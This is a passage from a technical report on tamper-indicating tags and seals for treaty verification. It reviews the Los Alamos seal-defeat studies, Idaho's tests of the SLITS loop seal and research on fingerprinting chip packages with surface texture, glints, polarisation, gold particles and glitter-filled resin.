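| Diode tag | Returned microwaves | Board or epoxy | None | Sensitive to temperature; ceramic board transferable |
| Cornerstone | Encrypted reply and movement | Bonded conductor and sensor | Contact or radio | BDM did not test a complete system |
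| Buddy Tag | Count of tags and record of motion | Nothing; same site only | None with the item | Motion detection unproven for slow movement |

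## How tags and seals are defeated

Cold, heat and misplaced sensors caused many of the failures in those tests. A host that wants to cheat can choose its method and needs only one that works. It has the tag in its building for years and can practise on spare copies in private.

### Six kinds of attack

Attacks differ in what the host has to achieve, and each needs its own safeguard.

| Attack | What the host has to do | Main safeguard |
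|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit | Make a copy that passes as the original | A random pattern with depth, read under several lamps and checked with a microscope |
| Transfer | Move the genuine tag to another item | Glue that breaks up before it lets go, or a pattern inside the item itself |
| Repair | Open the seal, close it again and hide the damage | Materials that are hard to join invisibly, and before-and-after images |
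| Bypass | Reach the item without disturbing the tag or seal | Inspection of the whole container, or an enclosure that shows damage anywhere |
| Early replacement | Swap the item or tag before the reference reading | An inspector who checks, tags and records the item in one visit |
| Corruption | Alter the reader, the reference record or the inspector's routine | Equipment that both sides have examined, signed records and a fixed procedure |

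Even a tag that nobody can copy or move gives no protection against the last three. Suppose a host replaces a missile with a mock-up the night before an inspector tags it. Every later reading will match, because the tag has been on the mock-up from the start. Only checking the object itself on the first day could expose the swap. With a chip, bypass could mean replacing the die under an untouched surface.

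Protecting the reference record from changes matters more than keeping it secret, since the host can photograph its own tag at any time. A digital signature on the file would reveal changes. Giving the host a signed copy would also protect the host from an inspector who alters the record to make a genuine tag fail.

The inspector's routine is harder to protect. Johnston and Garcia (2002), in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, describe burglars who shake a bank's windows every night to set off the alarm. After five nights the police come slowly or not at all, or the bank has switched the alarm off, and the burglars go in. Other adversaries wait for a guard or inspector to make a mistake. Johnston and Garcia argue that defeating a seal is mostly about fooling people, unlike defeating a lock, which is mostly about beating hardware. In their view, a seal is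 no better than the rules for using it, including those for buying and storing it, training the inspector and disposing of the remains.

### The Los Alamos results

Roger Johnston led the Vulnerability Assessment Team (VAT) at Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose advice on adhesive labels came up earlier, and later continued this work at Argonne National Laboratory. Johnston and Garcia (1996), in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, report on 94 seal designs, of which 28 were adhesive tapes, two were passive fibre-optic seals and three were electronic. The team counted a seal as defeated if someone could get past it without leaving evidence that the usual inspection for that seal would detect.

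All 94 seals were defeated. The 132 attacks demonstrated took between three seconds and 125 minutes, and averaged 4.3 minutes. The equipment and services for a first attack cost $56 on average and never more than $750. One person could carry everything, and all the attacks used ordinary tools and supplies, though some required an artisan's skill and a lot of practice.

Expensive seals were hardly any better at resisting defeat. The correlation between a seal's price and the time needed to defeat it was 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. On average, defeat time rose by about one second for each extra dollar.

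By 2006 the team had demonstrated 393 attacks on 244 designs, about 19 per cent of which had some role in nuclear safeguards. The average attack time had fallen to 1.4 minutes, and the median was 43 seconds. The team had added different seals and had ten more years of practice, so the shorter average doesn't show that seals had become worse.

Most attacks in the earlier study involved opening the seal, closing it again and repairing any damage, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Designers of treaty tags had put much of their effort into patterns that nobody could copy. If a host opens a loop away from the pattern and mends it, the pattern will still match.

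The attack times matter less for a treaty than how closely an inspector would have to look to find the damage. They measure how long a well-practised person needs at the seal, excluding the time spent inventing and rehearsing the attack. The difference between three seconds and two hours matters to a thief beside a parked lorry, but not to a host that has a container to itself for a year.

The Los Alamos team rated defeats on a four-level scale, according to how thorough an inspection they escape. A level 1 defeat gets past the normal inspection, and a level 2 defeat gets past an unusually careful look at the outside. A level 3 defeat goes undetected even when the inspector also opens the seal and examines the inside, and a level 4 defeat goes undetected even by the best forensic laboratory. In their 2002 paper, Johnston and Garcia put about 15 per cent of 289 attacks, or roughly 43, at level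 4 because they knew of no method that would detect them, though they acknowledged that they could not prove that none exists.

The results are better evidence about seals in general use than about a device like COBRA. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, notes that few seals seem to have been designed for disarmament. Sponsors also rarely paid for blind tests, in which inspectors examine a mixture of attacked and untouched seals without knowing which is which. The sponsors were usually satisfied with a description, a demonstration or a look at some attacked seals, so whether an inspector would have missed a particular attack was often a matter of judgement.

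Most of the remedies were cheap. Johnston and Garcia thought that small changes to most of the seals, or to how people used them, would make attacks much harder. They expected a large improvement just from telling inspectors which attacks were most likely. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) found in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* that users almost never made such changes. This may be partly because a security manager who accepts a recommendation can seem to be admitting past negligence.

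The team also designed new seals, described in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* (2006). An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of an opening until the inspector returns, which gives the host time to remove the evidence. An anti-evidence seal stores secret information and erases it as soon as someone opens the container. The host can't repair the seal without knowing the erased information, but it might still read the secret beforehand or stop the seal from detecting the opening.

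Even a weak seal can be useful in a treaty. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2010) points out that such a seal can give inspectors a reason to enter a nuclear facility, where they may learn a lot from looking around and talking to staff. It can also be a first step when a stronger measure is too difficult to negotiate. The danger is that governments will come to rely on the seal itself.

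### Idaho's attacks on SLITS

The Defense Nuclear Agency had the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory attack SLITS, BDM's inexpensive loop seal with a particle pattern in its joint block. Hill and colleagues describe three rounds in which the Idaho team tried to open seals and hide the damage, and BDM then ran mock inspections to see whether its inspectors would notice.

The first round used laboratory prototypes that BDM delivered in August and September 1991. Idaho wrote an interim report on possible weaknesses and supplied one attacked seal. Three teams of inspectors examined the seal separately, and all three found signs of tampering and worked out how the attackers had opened the loop. BDM also learned from the exercise that parts of the design made inspection harder than necessary. It changed the joint block to give a better view of where the loop enters, and made the loop more uniform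 so that a repair would stand out.

In spring 1992, Idaho received industrial prototypes for the second round, along with an inspection kit, BDM's inspection procedures and a Universal Reader. Idaho returned two seals and implied that it had attacked at least one. On 15 October, two teams independently identified the methods of attack while an officer from the Defense Nuclear Agency watched.

The last round took place at a meeting in Albuquerque on 7 January 1993. James Jones, who led the Idaho team, had planned to bring back ten seals, but the attacks ran into problems, so he brought six that his team had tampered with and one intact seal. He and the officer set aside four of the attacked seals because the damage was too obvious for a useful test. That left two attacked seals and one intact seal for the inspection. Both teams classified all three correctly, and neither needed more than five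 minutes to detect an attacked seal.

Two teams guessing at random would have had a 1 in 64 chance of both getting all three right, so the inspectors could almost certainly see the damage. But the final test covered only two attacks, and BDM's inspectors examined at most five attacked seals across all three rounds.

BDM concluded that SLITS had "no demonstrated vulnerabilities" and offered the highest level of confidence against a determined adversary with unlimited resources. The tests support the first claim much better than the second. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, rejects the idea that a seal can "pass" such an assessment. He and Garcia think that every security device has several weaknesses, and that an assessment that finds none is worthless. They also want dozens or even hundreds of samples, and assessors with no stake in the product.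 Idaho was independent of BDM, but BDM, which had designed SLITS, supplied the inspectors who decided whether the attacks had failed.

The inspectors also knew they were taking part in a test. Johnston and Garcia warn that people in this position are more alert than usual and often don't follow their everyday routine. After its field trial, BDM warned that any loop seal that relies on sight and touch is vulnerable to human error and carelessness. Some inspectors in that trial had failed to make good use of the light that escapes from a break in an optical fibre.

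BDM proposed improving the design with a lid that would visibly damage the particle pattern if anyone removed it. It also wanted to replace the dark hematite with shredded aluminised Mylar, because an inspector can see further into a semi-transparent pattern and damage would be harder to conceal. Tolk preferred hematite because its irregular grains are harder to copy. The better material therefore depends on whether copying or repair is the greater threat, and the Los Alamos results suggest that for a seal it is repair.

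It is unclear whether Idaho ever attacked the Universal Reader. The summary by Hill and colleagues describes an adversarial analysis of the reader, but their chapter on it describes an analysis of SLITS in which Idaho used the reader. The chapter reports problems with straps, switches and cables, but no results from attempts to make the reader accept a false tag.

### No known copy

To decide how secure a tag must be, Tolk starts with the adversary's motive. The motive suggests how much the adversary would spend on developing a way to copy tags and on making each copy. Tolk then considers how long the adversary will have the tag, or the data needed to copy it.

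Developing an attack can cost far more than repeating it. In the Los Alamos study of 244 seals, the tools and supplies for a first attack cost $78 on average, and repeating the attack cost 62 cents. Tolk's figure of several million dollars for a single copy applies to an adversary that badly wants to hide one strategic weapon. If most of that money goes into developing the method, later copies might be far cheaper, so an adversary might find it worthwhile to copy a tag a thousand times even if making only one copy would be too expensive.

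Tolk said in 1992 that nobody had demonstrated a practical copy of the pattern. Hill and colleagues go further, calling it "non-counterfeitable" and adding that the tag had passed an adversarial analysis by Lawrence Livermore. But a failed attempt shows only that one team did not succeed with the tools and time it had. The IAEA's requirements for a new loop seal, which White, Parada and colleagues (2024) describe in a paper on Puck, include an identifier that nobody can replicate. Testing can show that a seal fails this requirement but not that it meets it.

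Smartt and colleagues wrote in their 2014 report on the handheld reader that the particle tag had proven resistant to counterfeiting. Their experiment did not test that claim, because it compared two genuine tags. They also warned that a single technical advance by an adversary could make monitoring equipment obsolete.

Manufacturing tools have improved since Tolk's assessment, and laser-based 3D printers can now form details smaller than a micrometre. Smartt and colleagues estimate that the framed reader locates the centre of a crystal to within about 6.7 micrometres, and the handheld reader to within about 3.4. Fine detail may therefore no longer be the main obstacle to forgery. A forger would still have to make thousands of faces with the right tilt and shine, in a material that looks like hematite under a microscope. Machine learning might help a forger find a simpler structure that produces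 the right image under each lamp. It might also help an inspector detect small differences that the older software misses.

These changes are good reasons not to rely on an assessment from 1992, though they don't show that anyone can copy a particle tag. A convincing new test would give an outside team genuine tags, a reader, modern equipment and plenty of time. Inspectors would then examine the team's best copies mixed with genuine tags, without knowing how many were false. The team should also try altering part of a genuine tag, because this may be easier than making a full copy and the matching software is weak at detecting small changes.

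### A reader that both sides can trust

The host may fear that a foreign tag reader contains a hidden camera or transmitter. The inspector may fear that the host has altered the reader to accept any tag. Brotz (2019), in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, calls the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. In certification, the host checks that the equipment is safe and won't reveal secrets. In authentication, the inspector checks that the data are correct and complete.

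Both checks are hard because a reader contains circuit boards and software that neither side can judge by looking at the case. Brotz suggests checking the design at each stage of development. Engineers check that the circuit design meets the agreed requirements, that the list of connections matches the design, and that the board layout matches the list. They then compare the finished board with a trusted board of the same kind. They can test whether this comparison reveals changes by trying it on several deliberately altered designs. Brotz recommends borrowing methods from the chip industry, which already has to find errors in complicated circuits, and developing them jointly with other countries.

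In BDM's tests for electromagnetic interference, the Universal Reader's monitor, reader head and computer all gave off stronger radio signals than the military standard allowed. These were probably ordinary leaks from the electronics, but a host searching for a hidden transmitter would have had to find out what each signal was, so a quieter reader would have been easier to certify.

Random selection lets the host take equipment apart without destroying the reader that the inspectors need. Suppose the inspectors bring ten identical readers and have hidden a transmitter in one. The host picks one reader at random for the inspection and takes five of the others apart. There is a 10 per cent chance that the bugged reader goes into use and a 50 per cent chance that the host dismantles it and finds the transmitter. Bugging more readers does not help, because the chance that one goes into use and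 the rest escape dismantling falls to about 9 per cent with two bugged readers and 5 per cent with three. If the host supplies the equipment instead, the inspectors can make the random selection.

The method relies on the examiners recognising a hidden device. If all ten readers have the same well-disguised flaw, a random draw cannot expose it. Taking a reader apart also reveals how it works, which may help a forger.

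The two sides would then have to look after the chosen reader together. They could examine it jointly before and after each use, and between visits keep it in a case with one seal from each side. Neither could open the case alone without defeating the other's seal. Tolk suggests putting particle tags on the critical parts of such equipment, because swapping in an identical-looking component is one of the easiest ways to defeat seals and monitoring instruments. A host that replaced the reader's circuit board would also have to copy or transfer its tag.

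Joint custody does not protect against a dishonest or careless person on the inspecting side. *Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005) lists insiders among the threats that security programmes need to recognise and reduce. A second inspector could repeat a sample of readings with another reader and a separately stored copy of the reference record. An adversary would then have to corrupt both sets of equipment or both inspectors to pass off a false tag as genuine.

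### Taking tags back to the laboratory

Field inspectors have a few minutes and some hand tools to examine a tag or seal. Tolk thinks their work becomes much simpler if they may also take tags or seals at random back to a laboratory, because the prospect of that examination would deter most adversaries.

BDM hired the University of Texas at El Paso to suggest how a laboratory could examine SLITS. The university considered methods such as electron microscopy, X-rays and mechanical tests. It recommended neutron diffraction, which can reveal changes inside a material, and etching or dyeing the surface to show repairs. BDM claimed that the chance of a well-equipped laboratory missing tampering was "nil", but the roughly 43 level 4 defeats at Los Alamos are a good reason to doubt that.

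Random removal helps more when the host has attacked more seals. If a host has tampered with 10 of 200 seals and inspectors remove 20 at random for laboratory examination, they have a 66 per cent chance of taking at least one of the ten. If it has tampered with only one, the chance is 10 per cent. The laboratory must then find the damage. A host that needs to open just one container might accept those odds, but one that needs to open many probably would not.

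The treaty also has to allow inspectors to remove seals and take them out of the country. Inspectors can replace a loop seal on the spot, since one design, SLITS, would have cost less than $10. A particle tag should break up on removal, so the laboratory would receive only fragments unless the host also gave up the part the tag was stuck to.

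## Fingerprints and embedded particles on chip packages

A host can defeat a glued tag by copying it or moving it. If a chip package's own surface is random enough to identify it, there is no glued tag to move. Random particles can also be put on the chip or in a coating over it, so that cutting through disturbs them. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly to catch people who sell fake or used chips as new. They call both physical unclonable functions (PUFs), which are structures whose random manufacturing variations give a measurable response that is hard to reproduce. Experiments on chips have mostly not tested whether these PUFs are in fact unclonable.

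### The texture of moulded plastic

Most chips are packaged in moulded plastic. A plunger pushes hot liquid epoxy into a mould around the die. At least three-quarters of the compound is filler such as crushed quartz, in grains 20 to 100 micrometres across. The grains settle at random, and the plastic shrinks and forms tiny cracks and voids as it hardens. The mould's rough surface also leaves an imprint on the plastic, and that surface changes slowly as residue builds up on it.

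*COUNTERFOIL* (Dhanuskodi, Li and Holcomb, 2020) uses the surface texture of plastic packages to identify individual chips. The manufacturer sticks a numbered marker on each chip, photographs the plastic beside it, and publishes a digitally signed record of the surface details. A buyer later photographs the same spot, looks up the number and compares the photo with the record. A counterfeiter can copy the marker or move it to another chip, but the plastic next to it will not match the record.

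The record covers a square two millimetres wide, in which the software finds about 4,000 small details. It compares them much as the software Gonzales and colleagues used for particle tags does, but also corrects for perspective, because the buyer's camera may view the chip at a slight angle. The score is the number of recorded details that have a good match within two pixels of where the best alignment of the two images puts them.

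The main tests used 92 memory chips of two models, with cameras that cost $40 and $390. The researchers took the reference reading with one camera and the verification reading with another of the same model. For every combination of chip and camera, they could set a threshold that passed all the genuine chips and none from a different mould.

Chips from the same mould were harder to tell apart. In the worst case, a threshold that passed 90 per cent of genuine chips also passed 10 per cent of other chips from the same mould. The researchers then lined up the chips carefully under the camera instead of relying on hand-placed markers. For the larger chip model, two images of the same chip then shared at least 603 details, while images of two chips from the same mould shared at most 277. The mould therefore accounts for only part of the pattern, and a counterfeiter who stole it would still struggle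 to produce a match.

Dhanuskodi and colleagues also estimated how often unrelated packages would match by accident. Each recorded detail had about a one in a thousand chance of matching a chip from another mould, so an unrelated chip should score about four. If these accidental matches are independent, the chance of exceeding a threshold of 48 is 5.6 in 10³⁶. Like BDM's error rates for the particle tag, this probability is very low but doesn't cover deliberate copies. Independence is also doubtful, because one wrong alignment could make several details match at once.

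A check takes 150 milliseconds on a server processor. The robots that place chips on circuit boards take 0.7 to 2 seconds per chip, so a factory could check every chip without slowing down.

### Wear, heat and shiny surfaces

The researchers imitated rough handling by tumbling chips for an hour in a hobbyist's rock tumbler with water and coarse silicon carbide grit. A few hundred details still matched afterwards, and most of the worn chips scored above a threshold that rejects 95 per cent of other chips from the same mould. Heating chips to 170°C for an hour did not change the score. That is hotter than a processor normally runs, but an hour is a short test for a tag that has to last for years.

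How well the method works depends heavily on the type of package. The researchers tested it on five chips of each of ten other package types, and half of the results are below. They had to use a smaller patch on the smallest packages, which lowered the scores.

| Package | Average matches, same chip | Average matches, different chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ceramic, 14 pins | 358 | 3.9 |
| Plastic, 100 pins | 281 | 4.7 |
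| Very small plastic, 8 contacts | 12 | 2.1 |
| Wafer-level (little more than the bare die) | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Metal can | 0 | 0 |

The method failed on the wafer-level package and the metal can because the software found very few details on their reflective surfaces. It may also fail on AI accelerators, which usually have a metal lid or bare dies on top, but this concern does not apply to security chips in black epoxy.

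### Glints from a moving lamp

Shiny spots can also help authenticate a chip. In *Surface-Based Authentication System for Integrated Circuit Chips*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2024) fixed a tablet's camera above a chip and filmed for three or four seconds while a lamp moved towards the chip. As the angle of the light changed, tiny glossy points on the epoxy lit up and went dark, like the crystals in a particle tag.

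The software picks ten frames at random from each of two videos and marks the 100 or so brightest pixels in each frame, ignoring the lettering. It then compares each frame from one video with each frame from the other, making 100 pairs, and counts the bright pixels in each pair that match in position or are right next to each other. The highest count becomes the score. If a quarter or more of the pairs have no matching pixels, the software sets the score to zero, because a single good pair is then probably an accident.

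Liu and colleagues tested eight memory chips and reported an equal error rate of 0.0008, the rate at the threshold where false acceptance and false rejection are equally common. They derived this figure from curves fitted to the scores, because the scores themselves did not overlap. Eight chips with three videos each give only 24 pairs of videos that show the same chip. Even if all 24 pairs were independent, finding no errors would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the false-rejection rate is below about 12 per cent.

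A larger set of 36 chips, filmed with a phone, gave an equal error rate of 0.0033. When the researchers repeated the random choice of frames on 18 of these chips, the rate varied between 0.0012 and 0.0061. A rate of about three in a thousand may be good enough for a buyer with a doubtful batch of chips, but it is more than 3,000 times the one-in-a-million limit that BDM set for treaty tags.

The larger set also showed that package edges can cause false matches. The rounded edges caught the light in the same places on every package, so different chips appeared to share glossy points. When the software did not mask the edges, the equal error rate rose to 0.053. Liu and colleagues did not test worn chips or forgeries.

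### Polarised light and misleading accuracy

In November 2026, Khalilian, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization-Resolved Device Fingerprinting*, went a step further by measuring the polarisation of the light that a chip's printed marking reflects. They put a polarising filter in front of the camera and took a picture at every degree of a full turn. If θ is the angle of the filter, the brightness of each pixel follows

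I(θ) = ½S₀[1 + P cos 2(θ − ψ)]

where S₀ is the total brightness, P is the share of the light that is polarised, and ψ is the direction of polarisation. An ordinary photograph records only S₀. Fitting the formula to the pictures gives ψ as well, and a map of ψ across the marking served as the fingerprint.

The researchers compared four chips of the same type. In red light, ordinary images of different chips had an average correlation of 0.80 because all four carried the same lettering. Maps of ψ from different chips had a correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.89 for two maps of the same chip. Using ψ instead of brightness reduced the equal error rate from 1.6 per cent to 0.07 per cent.

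However, the two maps of each chip came from the two halves of a single turn of the filter, and nobody moved the chip in between. The result is good evidence that the four chips differ, but weak evidence that an inspector would get the same map a year later. The inspector also has to use the same colour of light for both readings. When the researchers took the reference reading in blue light and the verification reading in red, the fingerprints were useless.

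Khalilian and colleagues also found that high accuracy can be misleading. Their software could tell the four chips apart with 79 to 99.9 per cent accuracy even after they had shrunk each image to eight pixels. Eight pixels can't hold fine texture, so the software must have relied on something coarser, such as slight differences in lighting or in how each chip sat on the stand. The researchers acknowledge that their earlier, near-perfect results did not prove that a surface fingerprint existed. The same doubt applies to any high score from a few items, each photographed in a single session.

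They have also built a reader with no moving parts, which uses two flat lenses to record two polarisations at once. They have used it to read five devices, once each, so nobody yet knows whether it can recognise a device it has read before.

### Gold particles on silicon

Researchers at Purdue University have worked on adding a random pattern to a chip. In *Authentication through residual attention-based processing of tampered optical responses*, Wilson, Chen and colleagues (2024) let a drop of water containing gold particles 75 nanometres across dry on a piece of silicon. The particles stayed where the water left them. Under a dark-field microscope, which shows only scattered light, they appear as bright spots on a black background.

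The software measures the distance between each pair of the 56 largest spots. These distances stay the same if the sample is shifted or turned, so the microscope doesn't have to return to exactly the same position. A neural network called RAPTOR then compares the distances before and after some event and classifies the changes as tampering or ordinary wear. It was right 97.6 per cent of the time, compared with 91.2 per cent for the best of three conventional methods.

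All of the tampering was simulated. The physical part of the study consisted of 40 microscope images showing about 2,400 particles on plain silicon, not on a chip package. The researchers used these images to train software to find the particles. For the tampering test, a computer scattered points at random in a square. It imitated wear by moving each point a random distance, typically 5 per cent of the width of the image. To imitate tampering, it moved the points, tore the pattern along a line and filled the gap with new points at the same density.

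Even if a physical test gave the same accuracy, inspectors would get too many false alarms. If RAPTOR made errors equally often on touched and untouched chips, checking 100,000 untouched chips would produce about 2,400 false alarms. A real system might do better, because Wilson and colleagues deliberately simulated more wear than they expected in practice.

A different Purdue group has since made a pattern from a thin film that breaks up into islands of gold. Purdue University's *Gold nanoparticles create an unclonable security feature* (2026) describes a square code, half a millimetre wide, that contains thousands of separate random patches, each about a fifth as wide as a human hair. Software converts an image of a patch into a list of numbers, and is trained to produce similar lists for the same patch and very different lists for different patches. It identified patches with 99.9 per cent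 accuracy and still worked when the colours changed or the image shifted by up to 20 per cent.

These patches are physical samples, unlike RAPTOR's torn patterns, but the 99.9 per cent figure is for recognising a patch, not for detecting tampering or forgery. One of the researchers suggests that combining thousands of patches would make an item statistically impossible to forge. That would make an accidental match much less likely, but a forger who could copy one patch could use the same method on the rest.

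### Glitter and a camera inside the resin

A pattern on the surface can't reveal an attack from below. In *Glitter PUF* (2025), Moeskops, Aljuffri and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tried to protect a whole chip or circuit board by surrounding it with glitter. They assume an adversary who has the device in hand and wants to alter its circuits or extract a secret such as a cryptographic key. Such an adversary resembles a treaty host much more than a dealer in used chips does.

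The builder puts a wide-angle camera in the middle of the board with LEDs around it, pours clear resin mixed with glitter over everything, and closes the device in a light-tight box. When the device starts up, the camera photographs the glitter from inside, and the device turns the picture into a key that unlocks its memory. Cutting into the resin should change the picture and therefore the key. Some other protective covers need a battery to detect tampering, but the glitter records damage even while the power is off.

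A key has to be exactly the same every time, but photographs always vary slightly. The Delft team averages 20 pictures to reduce noise, then uses only the pixels that change least with temperature. It also sorts brightness values into bins. Suppose each bin covers 11 levels, and one runs from 22 to 32. A pixel that first reads 30 is near the edge, so the device stores a correction of −3, which moves it to the middle of the bin at 27. If the pixel later reads 33, the correction brings it to 30, which is still in the right bin.

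The device divides the chosen pixels into about 539,000 segments of three pixels each and combines each segment with a stored random number. It then uses a hash function to condense all the results into a 256-bit key, so an error in even one segment makes the whole key wrong.

To imitate ageing, the researchers put the prototype through 23 temperature cycles between −10 and 60°C. The picture changed at first and then stabilised, so they recommend taking the reference picture only after about 20 cycles. With one setting they tried, a few segments still failed during the temperature tests. A key made from every segment is wrong if even one fails, so an untouched device with that setting could lock itself.

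The team then drilled into the resin with seven drills, from 0.1 to 3 millimetres across, and took pictures along the way. Even after the smallest hole, only a small fraction of the segments were correct, and Moeskops and colleagues conclude that the device can detect a hole of 0.1 millimetres. But a picture taken before any drilling had already failed to match the reference to a similar degree, so something other than the hole, perhaps handling between the tests, may have changed the image. The evidence is better for larger holes, because with the strictest setting the number of correct segments fell sharply from about 1 millimetre upwards.

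Holes of 0.8 and 2 millimetres changed one corner of the picture and left the opposite side almost unchanged, although the designers had hoped that light bouncing between the pieces of glitter would spread a hole's effect across the whole picture. A hole far from the camera's view might therefore be harder to detect. The researchers tested only one prototype and did not try to refill a hole or imitate the camera's signal.

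The design is also slow. The best pictures needed exposures of 40 to 55 seconds, or 20 to 24 seconds with all five lamps on. Even at 20 seconds each, the 20 pictures needed to produce the device's key would take more than six and a half minutes. The team calls such exposures impractical for a product and suggests brighter lamps or smaller, more transparent glitter.

Sealing the reader in with the device creates problems that better lamps can't fix. An inspector can test her own reader before a visit, but she can't examine a camera under resin without destroying the seal. She would have to trust whoever built the device and rely on a message signed with its key instead of looking at the glitter herself. If the camera or a lamp failed, the device would lose its key, and nobody could repair it without breaking the resin. A thick layer of resin would also trap heat, which matters far more for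 an accelerator than for a security chip.

### From counterfeiters to states

Dhanuskodi and colleagues assume a counterfeiter who wants to make money. Their system succeeds if forging a chip costs more than the chip would sell for, and they explicitly exclude states that might spend large sums on attacking one important system. Khalilian and colleagues exclude physical copies of the surface from their study.

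According to Bauder's principles, any surface feature, including a package's texture, can be duplicated down to some limit of detail. Whether a state could copy the texture therefore depends on how fine its tools are. COUNTERFOIL relies on details about 10 micrometres across, which its designers say are too fine for a 2,400-dots-per-inch printer to reproduce. That would stop many commercial forgers, but a state could use much better equipment.

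*Clones of the Unclonable* (Marakis, Rührmair and colleagues, 2022) illustrates what such equipment can do. The researchers designed a random tangle of fine lines on a computer and used a laser to print it many times in plastic, as cubes 15 micrometres wide. Of 99 copies, 36 had visible damage. When the researchers shone a laser through the other 63, the speckled patterns of light were very similar, with a typical correlation of about 0.77. They then converted the patterns into strings of bits. On average, 30 per cent of the bits differed between copies, compared with 48 per cent between unrelated designs. In a classic earlier experiment, about 25 per cent differed between two readings of the same object. A reader that tolerated normal noise would probably have accepted many of the copies.

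A forger would not have the original design of the light-scattering cube, as Marakis and colleagues did. They think an outsider would find it practically impossible to work out the cube's internal structure, because light scatters many times on its way through. A package's texture gives much less protection because it is a shallow relief that anyone can measure from above. Dhanuskodi and colleagues measured one with an optical profiler and found that its height varied by about 8 micrometres. Marakis and colleagues note that laser printing can already produce shallow structures.

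Forgery would still take a lot of work. The patch that COUNTERFOIL checks is about 1.4 millimetres wide, slightly smaller than the recorded square, and has about 9,000 times the area of one face of those cubes. The copy would also have to look like filled epoxy. But the forger might not need to copy the relief. COUNTERFOIL compares single photographs, so a flat picture with fine enough detail might pass unless the inspector also changed the direction of the light.

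The moving lamp in Liu and colleagues' method should make a flat copy easier to detect, but their scoring rule loses some of this advantage. The rule uses the best-matching pair of frames, and a print of one well-chosen frame could match that frame almost perfectly. The print would also need to share at least one bright point with most of the other frames, which is a fairly weak requirement. A stricter rule would require a good match at every lamp position, as the particle tag's reader could.

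Purdue's gold patterns are also flat, so the principle that any two-dimensional pattern can be duplicated covers them. RAPTOR uses only the positions and apparent sizes of the spots, and it ignores spots with a radius below half a micrometre. Electron-beam lithography, a standard way to write patterns on silicon, can place dots much more precisely than that. The Delft glitter is closer to what Bauder recommended, because it is random, fills a volume and sits in a closed box where the host can't easily study it.

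A host might also attack the record or the software. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Counterfeit Prevention Systems Utilizing Physically Unclonable Surface Features*, Nakra, Rashid and colleagues (2025) studied similar fingerprints on paper packaging. They forged the digital features of a genuine surface without having the paper, and in other tests damaged the surface so that genuine items failed authentication. An inspector who brings her own camera is fairly safe from digital forgery, but a host that takes the pictures and sends them in could send a forged one.

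COUNTERFOIL also relies on an honest packaging company to make the first record. Under a treaty, that company might be in the host country, whose government could have it package a different die before anyone took the photograph. Inspectors could take their own reference reading later, but they would need some other way to check what was inside the package.

The host has a simpler option if it can replace the die after the reference reading and leave the top of the package intact. The fingerprint would still match because the surface would be genuine. Dhanuskodi and colleagues dismiss this attack because a counterfeiter would have to destroy one genuine chip to make one fake. Nakra and colleagues likewise assume that nobody can separate a product from its packaging. But losing one chip would be trivial for a state that wants a security chip to sign false reports.

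## What changes when the tagged item is a chip package

Sandia has put reflective particle tags on chips, but only to measure how well the tags stick. Merkle and colleagues applied the ultraviolet-cured mixture to integrated circuits, new circuit board and a ceramic used in electronics, as well as to steel, aluminium, painted metal and a clear plastic. They embedded a plunger in each thin layer and measured the force needed to pull it out. Each result is the average of five pulls.

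The historical recipe, 72 per cent hematite by weight, had the lowest pull strength. Merkle and colleagues give the results as bar charts, and the scale for this recipe ends at 2.5 pounds per square inch (about 17 kilopascals), so no average was higher than that. The scale for the other mixtures goes up to 20. At 2.5 pounds per square inch, a pull of 1.7 newtons, roughly the weight of an apple, would break a one-square-centimetre patch.

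A weak layer helps against transfer only if it breaks before it detaches from the chip. The plunger test can't show which would happen first, because it pulled on the resin and not on the bond with the chip. Merkle and colleagues attributed most of the variation to the cured resin itself, but they saw a general trend towards higher strength on organic surfaces, which favours moulded epoxy packages over metal lids.

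The newer two-part epoxy gave strengths 100 to 1,000 times higher, but in a different test, in which a metal plug pulled on the layer. Merkle and colleagues warn that the two materials can't be compared directly until the epoxy has undergone the plunger test. Samples on circuit board broke inside the epoxy. The epoxy tests did not include chips.

### A resin that softens at 50°C

The older resin changes from hard and glassy to soft and rubbery at around 50°C, its glass transition temperature. A missile left in the sun might exceed that temperature for a few hours, but a data-centre processor under load commonly runs at 60 to 90°C, often for months, so a tag on its lid could be above the transition for most of its life.

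The effect on the pattern is a matter of inference, because none of the Sandia tests read a tag on a working processor. The resin probably wouldn't burn or drop off. It lost only 0.6 per cent of its weight on heating to 325°C, and its pull strength at 71°C was, if anything, slightly higher than at room temperature. The greater risk is that crystals slowly turn in the softened resin. A turn of about one degree can be enough to hide a crystal from Sandia's framed reader. For a crystal 177 micrometres across, that moves one edge relative to the other by

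177 µm × sin 1° ≈ 3 µm

A tag could look untouched under a hand-held microscope and still fail the comparison. Smartt and colleagues describe the tag as stable through temperature extremes and years of service, but give no figures for continuous heat.

Softening might also help a host that wants to move the tag, because a glassy layer cracks when bent, whereas a rubbery one may stretch and come away whole. The pull tests at 71°C measured how much force the layer withstood, but not whether someone could slowly lift it off in one piece with a thin blade.

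Soldering is much hotter but lasts only minutes. Common lead-free solder melts at about 217°C, and the ovens used to solder packages to boards usually run 20 to 40°C hotter than that. The resin should survive this chemically, but its crystals might shift, so inspectors would do better to take the reference reading after the package is on its board. The shift could be useful if it meant that removing a package from its board spoiled the tag. A host could try to prevent this by heating the board from below while cooling the top, so inspectors would need to test the effect before relying on it.

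### How many crystals fit

The published recipe gives a rough count of the crystals in a small tag. Suppose the tag covers one square centimetre and is one millimetre thick, a volume of 100 cubic millimetres. If the resin's density is again 1.15 grams per cubic centimetre, hematite takes up about 37.5 per cent of it. If every crystal is a sphere with the average diameter of 0.177 millimetres, the number of crystals is

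N = (0.375 × 100) / (π × 0.177³ / 6) ≈ 13,000

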